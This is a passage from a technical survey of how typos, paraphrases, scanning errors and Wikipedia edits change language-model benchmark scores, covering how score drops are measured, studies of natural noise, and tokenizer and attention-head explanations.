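The pattern of errors can also help explain a score drop. Random flips should affect all labels in proportion to how often the model gives them. If 45 of the 50 lost reviews were positive ones that the classifier now called negative, something about the typos would be biasing it towards "negative". The RoBERTa model that mistook AAVE's double negatives for contradictions made this kind of one-sided error.

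A harder benchmark makes random and specific effects easier to tell apart. At 94% accuracy, 60 random flips would split into about 56 losses and 4 gains, so the example's 50 losses and 10 gains are no more lopsided than chance would produce. At 60% accuracy, the same number of random flips would split into about 36 losses and 24 gains, so 50 losses and 10 gains would be strong evidence that the transformation did more than disturb answers at random.

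A random disturbance can only pull accuracy towards the level of guessing, so accuracy well below that level also rules out this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B fell this low, scoring 10.7% with quotation marks and solved examples.

### Points, percentages and the level of guessing

A paper could report the drop in the example as 4.0 points, 4.3% of the clean score, a 67% increase in errors (from 60 to 100), or a 9% loss of the classifier's 44-point advantage over guessing. All four figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could get a very different impression from a reader who sees another.

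Comparing models by points lost or by percentage of score lost is unfair when their clean scores differ. If 5% of answers flip at random, a binary classifier with 94% accuracy loses 4.4 points, or 4.7% of its score, while one with 70% accuracy loses 2.0 points, or 2.9%. The better classifier looks more fragile on both measures, although the disturbance is identical and both classifiers lose 10% of their advantage over guessing.

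How we measure a score drop can reveal or hide a large difference between models. Romanou and colleagues found that typos lowered the scores of Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B by 9.3 points each. That was 12% of Qwen's clean score and 21% of Llama's. If guessing gets 25%, Qwen lost about 18% of its advantage over guessing and Llama lost about half.

The adjustment for guessing becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance, because even a small change in score is then a large share of the model's margin over chance. For someone who has to correct every mistake, the increase in errors matters more than any of these ratios. Reporting the clean score, the perturbed score and the score expected from guessing lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

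### What a net score hides

A transformation can change many answers without changing the score, so accuracy alone can hide its effect. Tran applied a function that confuses words such as "their" and "there" to the harder questions in the ARC science benchmark. The net change in score was close to zero for every model, even though around fifty of each model's answers changed.

McNemar's test would not detect this either. If 25 answers flip in each direction, the statistic is zero, because it depends on the difference between losses and gains. Detecting the instability requires comparing the 50 flips with the number that occur when the same model answers the unaltered questions twice.

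Run-to-run variation probably does not explain the flips here, because the models did not generate answers. The scoring software picked the option that each model rated as most probable. A near-even split suggests that many flips occurred on questions where two options were almost tied, since a small change to such a question can correct a wrong answer as easily as it can make a right one wrong. Tran presents the result as a preview of a larger study, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures its size.

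Even the number of flips understates how much a model's behaviour changes. On a multiple-choice question, a model may switch from one wrong option to another, which isn't counted as a flip because both answers are wrong. A tester interested in consistency should compare the answers themselves as well as their correctness.

### Separating difficult items from sensitive ones

Brittlebench summarises how much a model's correctness changes across many versions of the same questions. The calculation starts with a table in which each row is a question, each column is a version of the prompt, and each entry is one for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one. The entries vary because some questions are harder than others and because the model answers some questions correctly in only some versions.

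Let $p_i$ be the share of versions in which the model answers item *i* correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these shares. Each entry is 0 or 1, so the variance of the whole table is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and the variance within item *i* is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging the second quantity over all *N* items gives the prompt part:

$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \bar p - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2.$$

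The item part measures how far the items' shares are from the overall average:

$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2.$$

Adding the two parts cancels the sums of squares and leaves $\bar p - \bar p^2$, the total variance. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by this total.

Suppose a model answers two items correctly in every version, a third in half the versions and a fourth in none. Its average score is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Only the third item's result varies between versions. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four items. This is the prompt part of the variance, about 27% of the total.

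Romanou and colleagues found brittleness scores of about 50% for most open-weight models and above roughly 25% for the two commercial ones. For a model with 65% accuracy, a score of 50% would mean that two randomly chosen versions of the same question get different marks about 23% of the time. The average drops of a few points barely reflect this much instability.

Romanou and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because, with one run per version, any variation between runs counts towards the prompt part. In the four-item example, the model might answer the third item correctly half the time regardless of how the question is worded. The true prompt share would then be zero.

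Running each version several times would separate the two causes. Wang found that, when comparing models, variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation from the choice of questions, which suggests that repeated runs could matter a great deal. They should matter less for Claude, which Romanou and colleagues ran at zero temperature.

The brittleness score also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers each of four equally easy items correctly in 95% of versions. The prompt part is 0.0475, smaller than in the earlier example, but the item part is zero, so the brittleness score is 100%. Yet this model is steadier than the earlier one, because two versions of the same item get different marks 9.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% before. The prompt part is easier to interpret than the brittleness score because doubling it gives this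 percentage.

Prompt wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty was the larger source on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. But if a model guessed afresh on every version of a question, the prompt's share of the variance would also be near 100%. For weaker models on GPQA's graduate-level questions, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation as competence.

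Brittleness scores from different suites are not comparable, because a suite with heavier typos would increase the variance due to prompt changes for the same model. Within Brittlebench, the commercial models had less total variance, and a smaller share of it was due to prompt changes. Together, these are better evidence of the models' steadiness than the smaller share alone.

### When a transformation changes the ranking

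Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after every change. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases. Tran describes this as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which overstates the risk for any particular pair. Six models form 15 pairs, and one swap between neighbours changes the ranking.

The rank correlations measure how much the models' order changed, with 1 meaning no change. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Typos averaged 0.82. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth in a ranking of six models gives 0.83, so typos rearranged the typical ranking by about that much.

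The models' order is much more stable when scores are averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Without solved examples, the six models kept the same order under 9 of the 15 changes. Under each of the other six, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. In four of those six, the pair was Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose clean averages differ by only 1.7 points.

Some of the 63% may therefore be noise on individual benchmarks where the models' scores were close. A second run on the unaltered questions would show how often the order changes without any transformation, but Brittlebench reports only single runs. Quotation marks had a clearer effect, turning Qwen 3 8B's 2.8-point lead over Qwen 3 4B into a 6.5-point deficit. Anyone choosing between these two models should therefore find out whether their prompts will contain quotation marks.

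### The worst result in a group

Reporting only the worst of several transformations overstates the typical drop. The main results table in Brittlebench reports only the worst result within each group of changes. The comparison below uses averages calculated from the separate results obtained without solved examples.

| Model | Group | Largest drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Padding | 1.9 | −0.2 |
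| Claude Opus 4.5 | Words | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | Words | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Words | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Padding | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Padding | 21.6 | 9.5 |

The choice can even reverse the direction of the effect, as it does for Claude. Quotation marks lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, but spaces raised it by 1.5 and line breaks by 1.0, so padding helped slightly on average. Similarly, the main table lists a paraphrase drop of zero for Llama 3.1 8B, although the model improved under all three kinds of paraphrase.

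Picking the worst result creates an apparent drop even when none of the transformations has any effect. If the measured drops have independent random errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, the largest of three drops will average about 0.8 points, the largest of six about 1.3, and the largest of fifteen about 1.7. A group with more transformations will therefore look more damaging just because it is larger.

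To estimate the worst-case score drop fairly, a tester can use half of the items to find the most damaging transformation and the other half to measure its drop. Luck in the first half then cannot inflate the final figure.

### What to report

A sound report of a score drop states:

- the number of items, with the clean and perturbed scores on those same items and the score that guessing would get;
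- the transformation rate and the drop on altered items;
- the flips in each direction, with a paired confidence interval for the net drop;
- the number of flips between two runs on clean text, if the model's answers can vary;
- the result for every transformation tried, including those that raised the score;
- the share of altered items whose original label is still correct, and how the tester checked it.

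## Evidence from naturally occurring errors and edits

A natural perturbation is a change that people made in real text, such as a common misspelling or an edit to a Wikipedia article. If artificial changes resemble real ones closely, the score drops they cause should predict how well models perform on text that people write. Some researchers check this by collecting real misspellings and inserting them into a benchmark, which keeps the errors realistic, but the researcher still chooses how many to insert. Others use texts that exist in two versions, such as a scanned page and its corrected transcript, so the number and position of the changes are also real.

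Some authors use "natural" more loosely. Otmakhova and colleagues, for example, apply it to well-formed rewrites by GPT-4o.

### Real misspellings in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk tested systems that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They took French errors from Wikipedia's edit history, German ones from Wikipedia and language learners' texts, and Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced every word that had a known misspelling with one of its misspellings. This changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test sets, a much larger share than people usually misspell.

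BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A translation system called charCNN, which builds its representation of each word from the word's letters, had a BLEU score of 42.5 on clean French, 17.4 on French with real misspellings and 8.3 on French with a keyboard typo in every word. For German, the scores were 34.8, 14.0 and 6.4.

The real misspellings caused smaller total losses than the typos, but they affected fewer than half as many words, so the totals are a poor comparison of the two kinds of error. With 41% of the French words misspelled, charCNN lost almost three-quarters as many points as it did with typos in every word. This doesn't prove that a real misspelling does more harm than a typo, because further errors can lower the score of an already bad translation only slightly.

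Belinkov and Bisk also trained charCNN on altered text to see whether exposure to one kind of error helped with the other. The table shows the BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real misspellings | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled words, typos and real misspellings | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

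Training on typos almost eliminated the loss from typos but did nothing for real misspellings, and the reverse was also true. Training on a mixture of the two helped with both but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. The score of 36.0 is probably higher than the system would get on new misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same list and the system had already seen many of them. This overlap doesn't affect the finding that training on typos didn't help with real misspellings.

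A sample of about 40 natural German errors suggests why training on artificial errors failed to make the models robust to natural ones. Belinkov and Bisk attributed 34% of the sample to the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% to missing letters, such as "sebst" for "selbst". Their artificial errors replaced or reordered letters but never removed any.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got a better result in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) by adding random deletions and insertions to the training errors. On German text with 39% of the words misspelled, their system's score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss. The same training recovered 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Leaving out deletions reduced the German score to 15.0, while leaving out letter swaps barely changed it. Artificial errors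 can therefore prepare a system for real ones if they include the kinds of error people make.

The same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts. Scores changed from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these posts do not contain especially many spelling errors. They differ from standard text in other ways, such as their use of new words, emoticons, borrowings from English and abbreviations like "catho" for "catholique". Even a test with realistic typos is therefore a poor guide to performance on informal posts.

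### Wikipedia edits in reading comprehension

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used complete edits instead of single misspellings. Many reading-comprehension benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia, which stores every past version of an article. Wu and colleagues found the version of each passage that a benchmark used and replaced it with the next version in which an editor had changed that paragraph, leaving the questions and reference answers unchanged. They kept a passage only if all the reference answers to at least one of its questions still appeared in the new text.

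They did this for nine datasets and tested 42 models, including 16 older encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The two main datasets were SQuAD 1.1, in which each answer is a phrase from the passage, and SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions with no answer in the passage.

The encoder models' F1 scores fell only slightly, by 0.2% to 1.0% of the clean score on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest drop in the paper's main table, 3.06%, is for the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 only. On the unanswerable questions, ten of the 16 models scored slightly higher after the edits. The edits may have made models a little more likely to call any question unanswerable, which would lower scores on answerable questions and raise them on unanswerable ones.

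The scores of most of the larger models that Wu and colleagues ran on the full sets also changed by less than 1.5%. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, BERT lost 12 points in question answering after a single character change. However, the two experiments differ in much more than the source of the changes.

### Why most edits do little harm

The position of an edit seems to matter most. Wu and colleagues took 384 cases in which at least one encoder model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, and compared them with 384 cases in which every encoder model was right both times. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. The odds of a failure were therefore nearly five times as high when the edit changed the answer sentence. The true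 effect may differ somewhat, since questions that all 16 models answer correctly are probably easier.

Each passage had at least 500 characters, and the model needs only a small part of it to answer a question, so a typical edit leaves the sentence containing the answer unchanged. However, a function that puts typos in 30% of the words will usually damage that sentence.

Many edits improve the text, but even these can cause a model to fail. Wu and colleagues compared the purposes of edits that caused failures with those of edits that didn't, and found no significant difference. The most common kinds of edit were copy-editing and adding information. Copy-editing leaves ordinary words that a model has seen many times before, yet it contributed to more than 40% of the failures, apparently because it often changes the answer sentence.

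One passage listed business leaders who had studied at the University of Chicago, including a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. A longer version included several more names, among them the bank's former chief operating officer. When asked which Goldman Sachs chief executive had studied there, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B answered correctly with the shorter list but named the chief operating officer with the longer one. The extra names made the list more informative but included a plausible wrong answer.

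The number of words changed may not explain why natural errors and edits lower scores less than artificial ones. It plausibly does for misspellings, since scores fell steadily as Karpukhin and colleagues added more of them. For Wikipedia edits, however, the size of the edit had almost no correlation with failure. A long paragraph added after the answer may do less harm than one changed word in the answer sentence.

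The selection of passages probably reduces the drop too. Wu and colleagues excluded every question whose answer no longer appeared in the passage, whereas a random typo function can misspell the answer itself.

### The small average and the hard questions

Even when the average drop is small, edits can do much more damage on some questions. To study these questions, Wu and colleagues built two "challenge" sets. They compared adjacent versions of each passage and treated the version that caused more failures among the encoder models as the edited one. They then kept only the questions on which at least one of those models had failed, which left 234 from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

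The table shows how much the scores of four larger models changed on SQuAD 1.1, as a percentage of each model's clean score.

| Model | All edited passages | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |
| Falcon 40B | −0.8% | −9.8% |

Mistral lost 13% on the challenge set but gained slightly on the full set, so the edits must have helped it on other questions. Wu and colleagues chose the challenge questions in a way that leaves out most of these gains. The challenge set scores are good evidence that large language models share weaknesses with older ones, since the large models weren't used to select the questions. The scores aren't an estimate of how often a Wikipedia edit makes a model fail.

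GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set, a net loss of 17 questions, and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the SQuAD 2.0 set. How to interpret these losses depends on whether the questions were still answerable after the edits. Wu and colleagues gave people 210 edited passages on which at least one encoder model had failed. The people answered correctly in 86% of cases, so most of the failures were genuine. The false-alarm rate was therefore about 14%, compared with the 44% that Huang and colleagues found for word swaps.

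This check doesn't establish the paper's claim that edits hardly affect people, because the participants answered questions only on the edited passages and their accuracy on the originals is unknown. If about 14% of the challenge questions were also unanswerable after the edit, those questions alone could account for GPT-4o's losses of 5 to 7 points.

### Larger drops on other datasets

Wu and colleagues tested 13 language models on the other seven datasets without first selecting hard questions, and found larger drops. The average relative drop was 3.9% on BoolQ's yes/no questions, 4.7% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 8.6% on TyDi QA. It was 11% to 13% on three datasets of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and 22.2% on DROP, where many answers require counting or arithmetic.

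If these drops are real, the losses on SQuAD are tiny partly because its questions are easy. When a model has to combine several facts, an edit can interfere in more places. But the check that the answer still appears in the passage works best for SQuAD, where people copied the answers from the text. In DROP, an edit that corrects a number can change the result of a calculation, while the old answer still appears elsewhere in the passage by coincidence. A yes/no answer usually doesn't appear in the passage. The human check covered only SQuAD 2.0, so it cannot rule out changed answers in the other datasets.

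The results for DROP also vary a lot between models. Llama 3.2 1B lost 43% of its clean score, while the 3B version lost 8%. Relative drops can exaggerate such differences when clean scores are low.

### Retraining on edited passages

Wu and colleagues also retrained six encoder models with more than 5,000 edited passages added to the training data. On the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set, DeBERTa-large's F1 score on edited passages rose from 78.5 to 81.5, while its score on the originals fell from 92.5 to 91.8. DistilBERT, the weakest model, gained 4.3 points on edited passages but lost 7.0 on the originals.

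After training on edits, scores on edited passages rose in 10 of 12 cases across the six models and two challenge sets, and scores on the originals fell in 10 of 12. The way Wu and colleagues chose the questions could produce this pattern even if training on edits had no effect. They kept questions that the encoder models had answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, and some of those results were due to chance. A retrained version of the same model would not repeat all of those chance results, so it would probably do worse on the originals and better on the edited passages. Retraining the models on the original data with a different random seed would show how much of the gain comes from the edits.

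Training on artificial changes also helped, sometimes more than training on real edits. Wu and colleagues tried 13 kinds of artificial change, including deleted words and simulated scanning errors, and note the contrast with Belinkov and Bisk's result. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Belinkov and Bisk tested whether training on artificial typos prepares a system for real misspellings, while Wikipedia edits mostly leave text correctly spelled. Luck in the challenge sets could also have inflated these gains.

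### Scanned documents

Scanned documents contain many natural errors because text-recognition software often misreads old print. In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) collected historical books and newspapers with both raw scanned text and a corrected version. A language model wrote questions from the corrected text, and six other models answered them using either version.

The raw text had an average word error rate of 26% in English and 19% in French, measured against the corrected text. The share of responses that contained the exact reference answer fell by 4.0 to 8.7 percentage points in English and by 9.4 to 11.8 in French. The German results aren't usable, because native speakers rated the correctness of the reference answers at only 1.6 out of 5.

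The French text had fewer errors but, oddly, caused larger drops. The way the English text was corrected may explain this. Most of the English questions come from a collection of American newspapers that GPT-3.5 corrected, and it may have left errors in place or introduced new ones. On 513 English questions with manually corrected text, Gemma 2 27B lost 11.9 points, compared with 4.0 on the whole English set and 10.5 on the French set.

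Some of these losses come from the scoring, because a model that finds the right name but copies a scanning error in it doesn't match the reference answer exactly. When answers were scored by similarity in meaning, the English and French scores fell by only 1% to 5%. But that measure is too lenient, because two different names can have very similar embeddings. The real loss of correct answers probably lies between the losses on the two measures.

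Piryani and colleagues also had Gemma correct the scanned text before answering. Their results improved on two of their three measures, although they report an improvement on all three. The share of responses identical to the reference answer rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, while the share containing it fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. After the correction, Gemma may have answered more concisely without getting more answers right.

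How much accuracy a model loses on scanned text also depends on the text-recognition software. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) compared text-recognition models in a system that retrieves passages from scanned documents and uses them to answer questions. For history books, the share of correct answers ranged from 8.6% when GPT-4o transcribed the pages to 83.5% with a specialised model, Hunyuan-OCR. No recognition model did as well as a perfect transcript on any of the eleven document types. The overall error rate did not reliably predict the share of correct answers. On documents with unusual visual styles, recognition was 82.9% accurate, but the system answered only 53.0% of the questions correctly. A few misread words can lead to a wrong answer if the question depends on them.

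### Error rates in real text and in tests

The table compares the word error rates in Piryani and colleagues' scans with the amounts of noise in tests.

| Text or test | Share of words affected |
|---|---|
| Scanned French documents | 19% |
| Scanned English documents | 26% |
| Belinkov and Bisk's inserted misspellings | 40% to 51% |
| nlpaug's default | 30% |
| MulTypo | One, four or seven typos per ten words |
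| Brittlebench's default typos | About 50% |

nlpaug's default is thus close to the error rate of a badly scanned newspaper, and Brittlebench's is about twice as high. People who type their own messages presumably make far fewer errors than this, and Karpukhin and colleagues cite earlier research that found no high rate of misspelling on social media.

Testers often choose an error rate by judgement. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) puts typos in 10% or 25% of the words in each query, so that the meaning remains clear. These rates are a sensible limit on the damage, but they don't measure how often users mistype.

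Karpukhin and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in the input to a translation system trained on clean text. In German, the system lost 1.5 BLEU points with 2.4% of the words misspelled, 6.3 with 9.7%, and 21.7 with 39.4%. Across the three languages, each 1% of misspelled words lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The loss was roughly proportional to the error rate, so a test with 39.4% of the words misspelled would overstate the loss at 2.4% about fifteenfold.

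Language models may not follow the same rule. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, more than half of GPT-4o mini's total loss had already occurred when only 5% of the words contained a typo. A tester therefore can't estimate the effect of a low typo rate by scaling down the result from a high one, and should test the low rate directly.

A realistic test needs the right kinds of errors as well as the right error rate. In the maths test by Zhao and colleagues, errors from Wikipedia's edit history hurt performance more than the same number of simulated keyboard slips. A test with only one kind of change can also underestimate the drop in performance. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found that learner English and typos together generally lowered scores more than either did alone, though the combined drop did not equal the sum of the separate drops.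 Both the learner English and the typos were artificial.

A company with access to its users' messages can test a model on their actual errors instead of guessing the rate and kind of error. It can take a random sample of messages, have people correct only the mistakes, and run the model on both versions. The difference in score estimates how much the users' errors lower the model's performance.

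## Why scores fall and whether training on transformed text helps

The usual explanation for why typos hurt performance is that they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, starts with the bytes of the text. It then joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, based on how often those pieces occurred together in a large sample of text. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, such as " paper" with its leading space.

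If a look-alike function replaces the Latin "a" in "paper" with the Cyrillic "а", the word looks the same to a reader, but the new letter takes up two bytes instead of one. The tokenizer can no longer join pieces across that letter, so it splits the word into three tokens, " p", "а" and "per". A typo such as "papwr" also breaks the word into shorter pieces. Those pieces appear in many other words in the training data but rarely in this combination, so the model has little chance to learn that together they mean "paper".

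### Testing the token explanation

If broken tokens were the main cause of the drops, models that take letters as input should handle typos much better. The evidence is mixed. ELMo, which builds words from letters, lost the fewest points to character changes in Moradi and Samwald's experiments. But Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, which also does this, lost most of its translation score to keyboard typos. Letter input does not help much if the model was trained only on correctly spelled words. A decisive test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same data, one with tokens as input and the other with bytes.

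The explanation also implies that a change should do little harm if it leaves every word as a familiar token. Several results contradict this. Passive sentences and polite phrases contain only ordinary words, yet both changed many answers in earlier experiments. In an even simpler case from Tran, a function replaced "of" with "off". A model correctly picked wind when asked which option is not a form of precipitation, but picked snow when the question began "Which off the following". In one question where this kind of swap flipped the answer, the number of tokens stayed at 20.

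Tran's averages over 1,172 science questions also suggest that the number of tokens a transformation adds is a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy. Doubled spaces lengthened one question from seven tokens to nine but lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. Confusable words such as "off" lowered it by 0.85 points, stretched letters ("isss aaaa") by 1.88, and realistic typos by 2.30. A doubled space adds a token but leaves the words unchanged, whereas "off" is a common token with the wrong meaning. Tran argues that every transformation in the catalogue works by changing the tokens, but does not say which property of the change lowers accuracy.

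Broken tokens are therefore a plausible reason why typos and look-alike letters lower scores, but they don't explain well why rewording, grammar changes or misplaced words do.

### Following a change through the model

Two changes to a text can alter a model's output by similar amounts for different reasons. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *How Perturbations Propagate* by measuring a model's internal behavior as well as its output. They applied six kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages and ran the passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

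They measured the output in two ways. Output divergence is the share of the generated continuation that differs from the one the model writes after the clean passage. Loss measures how surprising the model finds each token of the passage, given the tokens before it. For a passage of *T* tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2, which had a loss of 3.92 on clean text.

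| Change | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

The percentages do not mean the same thing in every row, which may be partly why character changes look by far the most harmful. The typo function alters 5% of characters, which puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words, while the word function replaces 5% of words. Comparing typos at 5% with random words at 30% is fairer, and these two produced similar divergence (0.51 and 0.57).

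The loss figures need even more care, because part of the increase is unavoidable for any model. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If a function picks one at random, no model can predict it with an average loss below about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,257. Replacing 30% of the tokens should therefore raise the loss by at least 0.3 × (10.8 − 3.9), or about 2.1, even if the model predicts the other tokens as well as before. The actual rise was 4.7. Loss can also fall as more of the text is altered. With half the characters randomised it was 6.73, lower than at 30%, perhaps because the text had broken into single characters, which are easier to guess than whole words.

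Random tokens and random words are the best pair for Chan and colleagues' question because, at 30%, they changed the output almost equally (0.58 and 0.57). Random tokens caused the largest increase in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the model's internal activations vary in. The two changes affected attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use at each point, more similarly. Under both changes, the more a head helps the model continue repeated sequences, the more diffuse its attention tended to become (rank correlation 0.57 for random tokens and 0.50 for random words).

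These correlations describe how attention moved, not which heads caused the output to change. To get closer to a cause, Chan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran GPT-2 on the clean passage and stored the output of one head, then ran it on the altered passage with that stored output in place of the head's new one. If *O* is the loss or the output divergence, the head's recovery score is

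$$\frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{altered}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{altered}}} \times 100.$$

A score of 100 means restoring this one head undid all the damage. Patching helped most in heads with high "copying" scores, meaning heads that tend to raise the probability of the token they attend to. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the rank correlation between copying score and loss recovery was 0.76 for random tokens and 0.64 for shuffled ones. After Chan and colleagues accounted for each head's layer and weight size, the correlations were still 0.73 and 0.51. So the two kinds of damage seem to involve some of the same heads. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the copying heads may simply have more influence on the output in general.

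They could not patch typos, random characters, random words or synonyms, because the clean and altered passages must have the same number of tokens for their positions to match. This leaves the token explanation untested where it matters most, since typos harm performance partly by changing the number of tokens. The same problem affects their layer-by-layer comparison of activations. Similarity was lowest under typos and random characters, partly because the comparison was between tokens that no longer correspond.

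The choice of replacement matters as well as the amount of change. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens in the same positions either at random or with HotFlip, an attack that picks the replacements expected to raise the loss most. At 30% replacement, GPT-2's loss rose to 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with random tokens. HotFlip did more damage in all six models. Model size made little difference with random tokens, since output divergence at 30% was 0.57 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.58 for the largest. All six models are small by current standards, so these results don't show how damage spreads through a model such as GPT-5.

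### Changes that are easy to spot

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) instead asked what the most damaging transformations have in common. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, they proposed that models are most vulnerable to the changes they can most easily learn to detect. They call this ease of learning "learnability" and measure it in three steps.

1. They discard the real labels of a dataset and give each text a random label, 0 or 1. The texts in the two groups now differ only by chance, so a model has nothing useful to learn.
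2. They apply a transformation, such as keyboard typos, to texts in group 1, each with probability *p*. The typos become the only clue to the label.
3. They train a model on these texts. They then take new texts with the random label 1 and score the model on them twice, with typos and without.

If *A* is the accuracy on these new texts,

$$\text{learnability}(p) = A_{\text{perturbed}} - A_{\text{unperturbed}}.$$

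If the trained model answers "1" for 90% of the texts with typos and 20% of the same texts without them, the learnability is 0.7. A model that had learned nothing about typos would answer "1" equally often in both cases and score zero.

All the models detected the transformation almost perfectly when it altered every text in group 1, so the interesting differences appear when it alters only a few. Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure with eight values of *p*, from 0.1% to 100%, and summarised the results as the area under the curve of learnability against *p* on a logarithmic scale. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network, TextRNN, with six transformations from NL-Augmenter and two of their own. The table gives the average over the four models on film reviews (IMDB) and on pairs of questions that may be duplicates (QQP).

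| Transformation | IMDB | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Added or missing spaces | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| Shuffled words | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Doubled punctuation | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Keyboard typos | 1.58 | 0.81 |
| Random capitals | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Abbreviations | 1.79 | 1.11 |
| Look-alike letters | 1.93 | 1.65 |
| Leetspeak | 2.07 | 1.74 |

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models on clean text with the real labels and measured how much accuracy changed when they transformed the test set. Transformations that were easier to learn tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between average learnability and the change in accuracy was −0.64 on IMDB, −0.82 on Yelp business reviews and −0.70 on QQP. This link is not entirely obvious, because a model has to see a transformation during training to learn to spot it, whereas the models that lost accuracy had never seen it.

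One plausible reason is that both results depend on how strongly a change alters the model's internal representation of the text. A strong alteration is easy to detect and more likely to push the representation towards the wrong label. For look-alike letters and leetspeak, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the alteration comes from the change in tokens, but they do not test this. Shuffling must alter the representation in a different way, since it keeps every word whole. On QQP, models detected shuffled words more easily than typos.

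Changes with higher learnability, meaning those that were easier to spot, tended to lower accuracy more, but retraining also tended to help more with them. Zhang and colleagues added altered copies of the texts, with their real labels, to the training data and measured the gain in accuracy on altered test texts. The rank correlation between learnability and this gain was 0.76 on IMDB, 0.85 on Yelp and 0.75 on QQP.

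The second half of that result may follow from the first. If a transformation lowers a model's score by one point, retraining can recover only about one point, but after a 30-point drop it can recover far more. Zhang and colleagues reject this as the full explanation and argue that learnability causes both the harm and the gain. To support this, they would need to show that learnability predicts the gain among transformations that do equal harm.

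Because the labels are random, the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the typos themselves on the trained model. In ordinary data, typos might be more common in angry reviews, so a model could appear to react to the typos when it was reacting to the anger. Random labels break any such link, but they do not show that high learnability makes a model fragile, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

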